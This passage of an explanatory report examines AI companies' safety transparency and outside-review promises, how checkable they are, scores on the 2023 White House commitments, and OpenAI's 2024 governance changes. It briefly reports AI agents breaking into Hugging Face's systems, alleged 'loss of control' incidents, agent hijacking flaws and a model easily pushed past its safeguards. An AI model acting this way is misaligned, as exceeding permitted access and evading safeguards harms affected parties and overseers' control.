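# Transparency and outside-review commitments by AI labs after changes to their safety governance

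## What AI companies promise about safety, and how a promise can be checked

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made public promises about safety. Several of these were promises to publish more about their models or let outsiders test them, made around the time the company closed a safety team or set up a board committee. Most of the promises are voluntary, and a company that breaks one rarely faces a penalty, so it matters a good deal whether outsiders can tell that a promise has been broken.

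### Changes in who decides

A governance change is a change in who inside a company decides on safety, and there are four kinds. A company can create or dissolve a team, as OpenAI did in May 2024 when it disbanded its Superalignment group, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. A company can also set up a committee. Anthropic promised an executive risk council in October 2024 and confirmed in spring 2025 that it had one, as NBC DFW reported in *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A company can rewrite its safety policy, as Anthropic did that same spring when it specified which model abilities would trigger extra security. Finally, a company can change its legal form, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

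After an AI lab changes its safety governance, outsiders see very little of what happens next. They don't know how often a new committee meets or who, if anyone, took over the work of a dissolved team. Labs' promises to publish and to admit outside reviewers are supposed to provide this information.

### Promises to disclose

A transparency commitment is a public promise to disclose something. The most familiar is the promise to publish a system card (some companies call it a model card), which accompanies a model and describes its abilities, risks and safety tests. System cards often include outsiders' findings alongside the company's own, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies.

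A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its central promises are conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies, compares three, and finds that all three companies intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties. It also notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more.

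A risk report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models, which it publishes with redactions. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a risk report argues for a conclusion about how much danger the company's models pose. Incident reports cover particular failures, such as the 2026 episode in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A promise to report incidents is the hardest of the four to specify, because nobody knows in advance what the incident will be. Its value depends largely on what the company has agreed to count as an incident and how soon it must report one.

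### Promises to let outsiders in

An outside-review commitment is an AI company's public promise to let outside evaluators test its models or examine its safety work. Outside evaluators are people or organizations that the company does not employ.

The oldest form of outside review is testing before release, which OpenAI has arranged since GPT-4 in 2023. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three versions. Outside laboratories run their own tests on early copies of a model, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Subject experts try realistic tasks and score how much the model helped. Where a test needs equipment that few outsiders have, reviewers critique the company's method instead of repeating the work. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. It retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, then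 asked outsiders to critique the procedure.

Outside testers who receive only a finished model can miss serious risks. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst harms could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the monitoring and controls around a model, which these testers don't see.

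Government bodies also test models, chiefly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI could take control about half the time.

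An evaluator can also check the argument in the company's own risk assessment instead of testing the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator (OpenAI's term is "embedded assessor"), an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to internal systems. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such evaluators employee-like access, meaning access to internal tools, documents and staff comparable to what the company's own risk staff have. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such an evaluator can follow a model through training and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement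 that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### What makes a promise checkable

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out to score companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. The wording gave them no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original text. This did not remove all the ambiguity. For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which became the question of whether a company empowers those teams, and a scorer still has to decide what counts as empowering them.

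Six features make a promise easier to check. One is a firm verb, because a company can clearly break a promise that it "will publish" something, but can hardly break one that it "will explore" or "aim to" do so. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" also make a promise harder to break. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, uses that phrase to describe when its member firms carry out outside assessment, and the firms presumably judge what is appropriate. Another feature is a date, or an event that sets the deadline, such as a model's release.

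The scope of a promise can decide whether it applies to a company at all. The promises companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market. When more companies signed in September, the text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company trailing the leaders might never build a model covered by the July wording, but the September wording would cover its next flagship. Scope also includes which decisions a promise covers. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies never said how test results would affect the decision to release, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its promise.

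The remaining features are a named checker, the access that checker has, and the checker's right to publish. Companies have kept the most control over publication. A redaction right is a company's agreed power to remove certain information from an evaluator's report before publication, and its scope varies widely. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 go well beyond redaction by requiring the company's written approval before an evaluator publishes anything. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced with METR in October 2026, Anthropic can insist on cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fall between these two. OpenAI may ask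 Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, also addresses what evaluators can do with an urgent concern, an issue that applies mainly to embedded evaluators. It calls for clear escalation mechanisms and for detailed public reports at least every quarter.

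A company can keep its transparency promises without making its safety claims checkable. For example, it might publish a risk assessment on the promised day that no one can test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science, because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo, 2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to falsify them and report the results publicly. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve Cotra's worry that reliable methods for testing the hardest claims don't yet exist.

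### One promise, written twice

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, dissolves its safety team and announces, "We will explore more outside testing of our models." If no outside testing follows, Larkspur can reply that it explored the idea, even if only in one meeting, and decided against it. To show that Larkspur broke its promise, a critic would have to prove that nobody at the company ever considered outside testing, and any such proof would be in Larkspur's internal records.

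Suppose Larkspur instead announces: "From 1 March 2027, the Harrow Institute will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before we release it to the public. Harrow will have the model, with safeguards switched off, for at least 20 working days, and will publish its findings within 30 days of release. We may remove only customer data and instructions for making weapons from the published findings."

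Plenty of facts would break this version:

- Larkspur releases a new model in April 2027 that Harrow never tested.
- Harrow gets the model for eight working days.
- Harrow gets only the version with safeguards on.
- Thirty days after release, no findings have appeared because Larkspur is still holding them.
- Larkspur cuts a passage that contains neither customer data nor weapon instructions.

Anyone who knew the due date could notice the missing report. Harrow could see the other breaches, but the public would learn of them only if Harrow were allowed to speak about them, which is why the right to publish matters so much. The promise still has gaps. Larkspur could use a dangerous model internally for a year without releasing it, or skip the test by calling a large upgrade a minor update. It also hasn't said what it will do if Harrow finds a serious problem.

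### Who can check

A company can see all of its own safety work, but it also has the strongest reason to judge that work favourably. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice of companies writing their own tests and grading themselves. Brundage and colleagues write that commercial deadlines can push an internal safety team to narrow its work or sign off early.

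A board can demand any document and, at some companies, delay a release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give boards the full report even when the public gets a redacted one. But directors mostly rely on what executives tell them, and they seldom publish their conclusions.

A paid evaluator can see only what its contract allows. In November 2026 the founder of one AI safety group complained that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Payment raises a separate problem. OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, whatever they find, and some decline. METR is funded by donations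 but accepts free access and usage credits from the companies it assesses. In a September 2026 letter, reported in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 researchers said that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and no pay that depends on their findings. Even an evaluator that meets those conditions may depend on the company for its role, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Experts raised this concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

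Government testers have national security expertise that private evaluators often lack. But they work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so the company largely decides what they see.

Journalists and campaign groups have no inside access, but they can compare what a company published last year with what it publishes now. These documents don't always show what the company did. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim found no mention of safety tests in the Chinese company's system card and could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or run them without reporting them. If a company promised to publish test results and none appear, it has broken its promise. But if it promised only to run tests, outsiders can't tell from missing results whether it kept that promise.

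A court can order a company to produce documents and make its executives testify. But it acts only when someone sues, usually after the harm has happened, and it enforces legal duties, which a promise in a blog post may not create. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The litigation could bring out internal evidence about these incidents that no evaluator has published.

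### Four questions and five verdicts

The same four questions apply to every case. What changed inside the company? What exactly did it promise? Who could check? And what had the company done by 6 December 2026? The answer to the last takes the form of one of five verdicts:

- Kept: the company did what it promised, in full and on time, and public evidence supports this.
- Partly kept: it did some of what it promised, or did it late, or for fewer models.
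- Not kept: the promise fell due and the company had still not acted on it by 6 December 2026, or had acted against it.
- Replaced: before the promise fell due, the company withdrew it or put a different one in its place.
- Too vague to judge: the wording leaves no fact that an outsider could establish as a breach.

If only part of a promise had fallen due by that date, the verdict covers that part.

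"Replaced" is the verdict most open to dispute. In its September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety measures, by the time its models reached the third level. It revised the policy in October 2024 and released its first third-level model in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had still not produced the detailed warning-sign tests included in the 2023 promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

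Neither "kept" nor "not kept" describes that promise accurately. Part of what Anthropic had promised never appeared, but the company had openly adopted different terms by the time a third-level model arrived. Karnofsky (2024), who has since joined Anthropic, defends early and rather vague commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* as first drafts that companies should improve as they learn, and suggests that critics watch how often companies revise them. It is reasonable to allow revisions, because companies would have a reason to promise nothing until they were certain if every revision counted as a breach. Revisions still need to be recorded, or a company could escape any promise by rewriting it just before it fell due. The verdict for revised promises therefore applies whether the new terms are stronger or weaker, but only if the company adopts them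 before the promise falls due. If it misses the date and then edits the policy, the promise counts as not kept.

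## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies scored on them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about AI to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a slightly different text that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These promises are a useful baseline because all sixteen companies promised nearly the same things and researchers have since checked every company against one standard, although the promises did not follow a governance change at any one company.

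### What the companies promised

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do or help with. In the White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies commit to a detailed red-teaming regime for every major public release within scope, drawing on "independent domain experts." The regime must give significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias, where these are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. The text does not specify how many experts a company needs, how long they get, or whether they may publish what they find.

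The promise on information sharing is weaker. Companies will "work toward" telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They firmly commit only to setting up or joining a forum on safety standards, which "can" then help members share information about risks. A company could keep that commitment by joining a forum, even if it shared nothing there.

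Public reporting is the easiest of the eight commitments to check. Companies committed to publish a report for each significant new model in scope, covering its safety evaluations, main limitations, effects on societal risks and adversarial testing results. They may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The other commitments are to secure unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, research societal risks, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

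The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify who decides whether a regulation meets that standard. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

Nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported shortcomings in red-teaming and noted that no binding US rules ensured that companies kept their promises. Several people told the outlet that the promises were still a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation. Companies later made similar promises, including at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

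### The scores

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, making 480 judgements in total. They accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, system cards and policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected documents by hand and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. Two of them independently scored every item, each supplying a source and a quotation, and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). All four authors settled the rest by discussion. Disagreement on about a quarter of the items is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and they attributed much of it to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

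The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the authors doubt that time explains the gap. They suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. This comparison is nearly the same as the first, because the Forum's six members were all the July signers except Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Membership also earned each company two points directly, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that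 shares information on risks. Together those points are worth 6.7 percentage points, a small part of the gap.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three possible points, and most companies earned none. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The difference matches three points that Palantir received by default because, as far as the authors knew, it does not develop frontier models.

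Default points matter more for the commitment on labelling AI-made audio and images, where the average score was 92.2%. Eight companies got all four points automatically because their main models don't produce audio or images. Anthropic's score of 80.0% includes four such points. Apple makes image models and got none of the four points. Getting all four would have doubled its score. Small differences in the ranking therefore don't mean much.

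### One score, worked through

The promise to use independent experts in red-teaming became a single indicator, "External red-teaming". To earn the point, a company had to describe a structured exercise devoted to outside red-teaming, explain what the outsiders did, and distinguish their work from its own internal testing. Bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, did not count.

OpenAI got the point because it had launched a Red Teaming Network, a community of outside experts who inform its risk assessments. Microsoft got zero because it had written that it was building capacity for external red-teaming but did not make clear whether outside experts had tested its models. Salesforce also got zero because it had reported two outside exercises, but its description left unclear whether they were structured and organised. The point is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total score.

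Eight of the 16 companies scored on outside testing. Four of them (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) did so by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. That seems generous, since the promise covered every major release and a single event can't show that a company tests each one. Salesforce, which didn't score, may well have done more outside testing than some companies that did.

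Another indicator, which only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, required red-teaming to cover all the listed risk areas. This looks too strict for the September signers, who had promised to cover only the risks relevant to their models. A zero for a company that sells business software may therefore not reflect a broken promise.

### What a zero means

A company can score zero because it did nothing, because it did the work but published nothing about it, or because the search missed a document. By the paper's own account, companies often bury or remove relevant pages, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish.

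Wang and colleagues answer that disclosure is part of the duty. They think it fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises with a good deal of publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. A company can raise its score by publishing more, and most could do so without harming their security or their business. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done on each promise six months after making it. They praise a page on which Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions, though they don't endorse the actions as sufficient.

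The argument about what companies ought to do is convincing, but a score of zero on model weights is not evidence that a company left its weights unguarded. Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep security details secret, as the paper acknowledges.

The scores on public reporting deserve more weight, because failing to publish a report is itself a breach of that commitment. Companies averaged 64% on it. All 16 described what their models could do, which they also had a commercial reason to do. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that met the authors' standard, which required tests for severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. However, the authors scored each company's flagship model without establishing whether it was powerful enough for that company's version of the commitment to apply.

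Based on evidence through the end of 2024, the signatories as a group partly kept their commitments to public reporting and outside red-teaming. Half of the companies could show some outside red-teaming, though rarely for every release. The promise to "work toward" sharing information is too vague to judge, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal arrangements to give a US government institute access to their models.

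### A second set of grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies against absolute standards rather than their own promises. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, graded the companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Like Wang and colleagues, they used company documents, but they also had press reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains. Panellists graded each domain as a whole, weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and kept their individual grades confidential. This makes a grade harder for an outsider to trace back to its evidence than a point in Wang and colleagues' study.

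The institute campaigns on AI risk, and this affects what it measures. One of its ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company could publish excellent safety reports and still do badly on both. Panellists set the grades, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

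| Company | Wang and colleagues: indicators met, end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment, 2026 | Future of Life Institute: information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | B- |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 76.7% | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | not a signatory | D- | D |

The Index grades outside testing as part of risk assessment rather than separately. Three of the six risk assessment indicators cover independent review, testing by outsiders before release, and bug bounties.

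Both assessments put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. They differ on who comes first: OpenAI led in the earlier study, while Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the Index, a C+. They differ more on how good the leaders are. OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks for red-teaming from Wang and colleagues, but only a C+ for risk assessment from the panel. The panel made its assessment eighteen months later and covered more, including the companies' internal tests. It also looked harder at the outside testing. The panel found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders didn't finish testing until after a period of broad use inside the company. None of this would have lowered a company's score in the earlier study, because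 the 2023 promise included nothing about payment, audits or internal use.

The two assessments also treat nondisclosure differently. The Future of Life Institute does not assess how companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Wang and colleagues gave companies a zero when they disclosed nothing about it, which produced the study's most striking result. Leaving the subject out is fairer to a company that keeps its good security secret, but it also means that companies aren't penalized for disclosing nothing. The institute concedes that in other areas it, too, often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

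### Reading a governance change from a score

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, within the period that Wang and colleagues examined. OpenAI still earned nothing on the indicator for empowering trust and safety teams, because Wang and colleagues found no mention of such a team. Microsoft and Cohere also earned nothing on it, though Microsoft has a responsible AI council and Cohere has a Responsibility Council. Google got the point because its trust and safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection got it because its safety team has authority to block malicious users. Looking for specific powers like these seems the right test, since a new committee may have none.

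The scoring is much less sensitive to losses, because it deliberately credits constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicts them. A company can therefore close a safety team without losing a point if it has other safety work to show. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in the same year and still got the point for advancing AI safety research because of its safety framework. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

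The study also scored companies only once, so it can't show change over time. The Index, now in its fourth edition, can. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to advanced AI risks after a leadership reshuffle. xAI fell from D to F. But between those editions the Future of Life Institute added a panellist and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. Any of these could change an overall grade even if the same people still made the decisions on safety.

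Scores on individual items are more informative than total scores. If a company published safety evaluations with every major model before a reorganisation and stopped afterwards, anyone can confirm that from the documents. It is harder to tell whether the reorganisation was the cause, because a new competitor or a rushed launch could have had the same effect.

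## OpenAI in 2024: a board safety committee and its five recommendations

Within six months in 2024, OpenAI closed two safety teams and created a board committee on safety. It also adopted five recommendations from that committee, two of which concerned transparency and outside testing. OpenAI worded those two so loosely that it could hardly have broken them. Its conduct over the following year is more informative. It gave outside testers fairly deep access to some models, but it published safety results late for one important product and issued no system card for another.

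### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute here means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In May 2024 the team's leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left within days of each other. OpenAI then reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute.

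Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in a post signed by both men that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Google and Meta had also dispersed safety staff and, like OpenAI, argued that safety work should take place throughout a company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better at winning resources and a say in decisions.

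The compute promise suggests the critics had a point. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

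Although the promise included a number, only insiders could check it, because outsiders couldn't see the chip budget. The public learned of the shortfall because insiders talked anonymously, at some risk. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

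### The committee and its review

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after the team closed, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with three other directors, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of security, alignment science and preparedness (OpenAI's term for its work on catastrophic risks). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

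The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of the managers who ran those processes. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman's involvement could attract scrutiny, given what Leike had just said about the company.

OpenAI promised that, after the full board had considered the results, it would publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. The update appeared on 16 September, three weeks after the 90 days ended on 26 August. OpenAI had set no publication date, so it kept this promise. But the promise covered only adopted recommendations, and OpenAI published a summary of those rather than the review itself, so outsiders can't tell whether the board rejected any of the committee's proposals.

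The first recommendation was to make the committee an independent oversight committee of the board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was no longer on the committee, and OpenAI later declined to tell Obsolete why. The members were still OpenAI directors, so the committee was independent only of management.

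The committee's powers also grew. Executives would brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models after release. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI said the committee had already examined the launch criteria and test results for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not promise that the committee would publish anything.

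The committee is not publicly known to have delayed a release. Kolter confirmed in a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press that it could do so, but he declined to say whether it ever had, according to the version carried by the news agency UNB. In the same interview, also carried by Fortune (2025), he described a broad remit that covers chatbots that harm people's mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction. His silence is equally consistent with a committee that gets problems fixed before launch and one that approves whatever executives bring it. If OpenAI disclosed even the number of delays each year, outsiders would have some evidence to judge by.

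### The end of AGI Readiness

In October 2024, a month after adopting the recommendations, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. The team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the team's economists would move under the company's chief economist and the rest would join other teams. Some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI also later disbanded, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

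Brundage's account was much friendlier than Leike's. He wanted to be independent of the industry and freer to publish, though he thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publication. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC DFW, that OpenAI fully supported his decision.

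The teams Brundage had led over the years started OpenAI's outside red-teaming programme and drove its first several system cards. OpenAI was therefore dispersing some of the people with the most experience of both practices just after it had said it would look for ways to do more of them. Both practices continued, so the effect of the breakup is hard to judge.

### "Look for more ways": what OpenAI published

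The recommendation on transparency contains one forward-looking sentence: "We will look for more ways to share and explain our safety work." The rest describes system cards that OpenAI had already published. OpenAI did not promise a card for its next model, or set a deadline or minimum contents, so no later conduct could clearly breach this wording.

In February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a report on how it was carrying out its earlier voluntary commitments. It lists system cards for GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The list is accurate but leaves out complaints about the cards' quality. The December 2024 card for o1 had drawn criticism because some of its benchmark results came from a different version of the model than the one customers got.

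By then, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, without a card. In the February update, it promised to publish one "before we expand access." The card came out weeks after the launch. The delay did not necessarily break the promise, which concerned wider access, but the first customers were using the tool before OpenAI had published any safety results for it. Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI called Deep Research a frontier model in the card, and that it had committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publishing safety results for frontier models at launch.

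GPT-4.1 was a clearer gap in OpenAI's safety reporting. OpenAI launched it on 14 April 2025 and told reporters that it would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model." Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that the model's improved performance made a safety report all the more important. SplxAI, which sells AI red-teaming, then tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop.

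The day after the launch, OpenAI made a much firmer promise. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it committed to keep publishing its findings on catastrophic risks "with each frontier model release." Anyone can see when that deadline arrives, but OpenAI decides which models count as "frontier." Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to this in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), saying that companies were using technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing tests of powerful models. The word "with" also leaves the timing a little loose. OpenAI listed Deep Research among the releases for which it had already published findings in this way.

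OpenAI did publish cards for o3 and o4-mini, which followed that April, and for GPT-5 that summer. In May 2025 it added another way to share its safety work, the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of internal test results that it said it would update more often, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported. OpenAI's head of safety systems argued that GPT-4.1's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models, which is a reason to publish a shorter card but not obviously a reason to publish none.

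### Shorter testing

The value of a system card depends on the tests behind it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for those tests. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless".

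The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more specific complaints from the newspaper. The first was that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model from before the end of training, and then released a later version. The second concerned OpenAI's promise to run certain tests on models fine-tuned, or trained further, to be better at something dangerous. These tests help show what a determined attacker might get out of a model. OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The card for o3-mini, released in early 2025, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but for no newer fine-tuned model.

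OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing time, but it can't speed up a laboratory study or give an outside expert more time to think.

None of the five recommendations set a minimum testing period, so OpenAI could cut testing from months to days without violating any of them. The fine-tuning promise came from OpenAI's 2023 safety framework. Reported evidence suggests the company had partly kept that promise by April 2025, when it rewrote the framework and dropped the general requirement.

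### The 2025 Preparedness Framework

The fifth recommendation was to create one integrated safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. OpenAI did not name a document that fulfilled this recommendation, but the obvious candidate is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the safety framework it first issued in December 2023.

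The new version tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

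For each model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group can ask for deeper tests. It then recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse decisions.

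This is more detailed than anything in the September 2024 announcement, but the launch criteria still depend on judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's own staff assess whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes how little the document specifies about the level of assurance and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment." The document also doesn't record that the committee approved it. Under its amendment procedure, the advisory group reviews changes and leadership decides on them.

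OpenAI had to answer three main criticisms of the new version:

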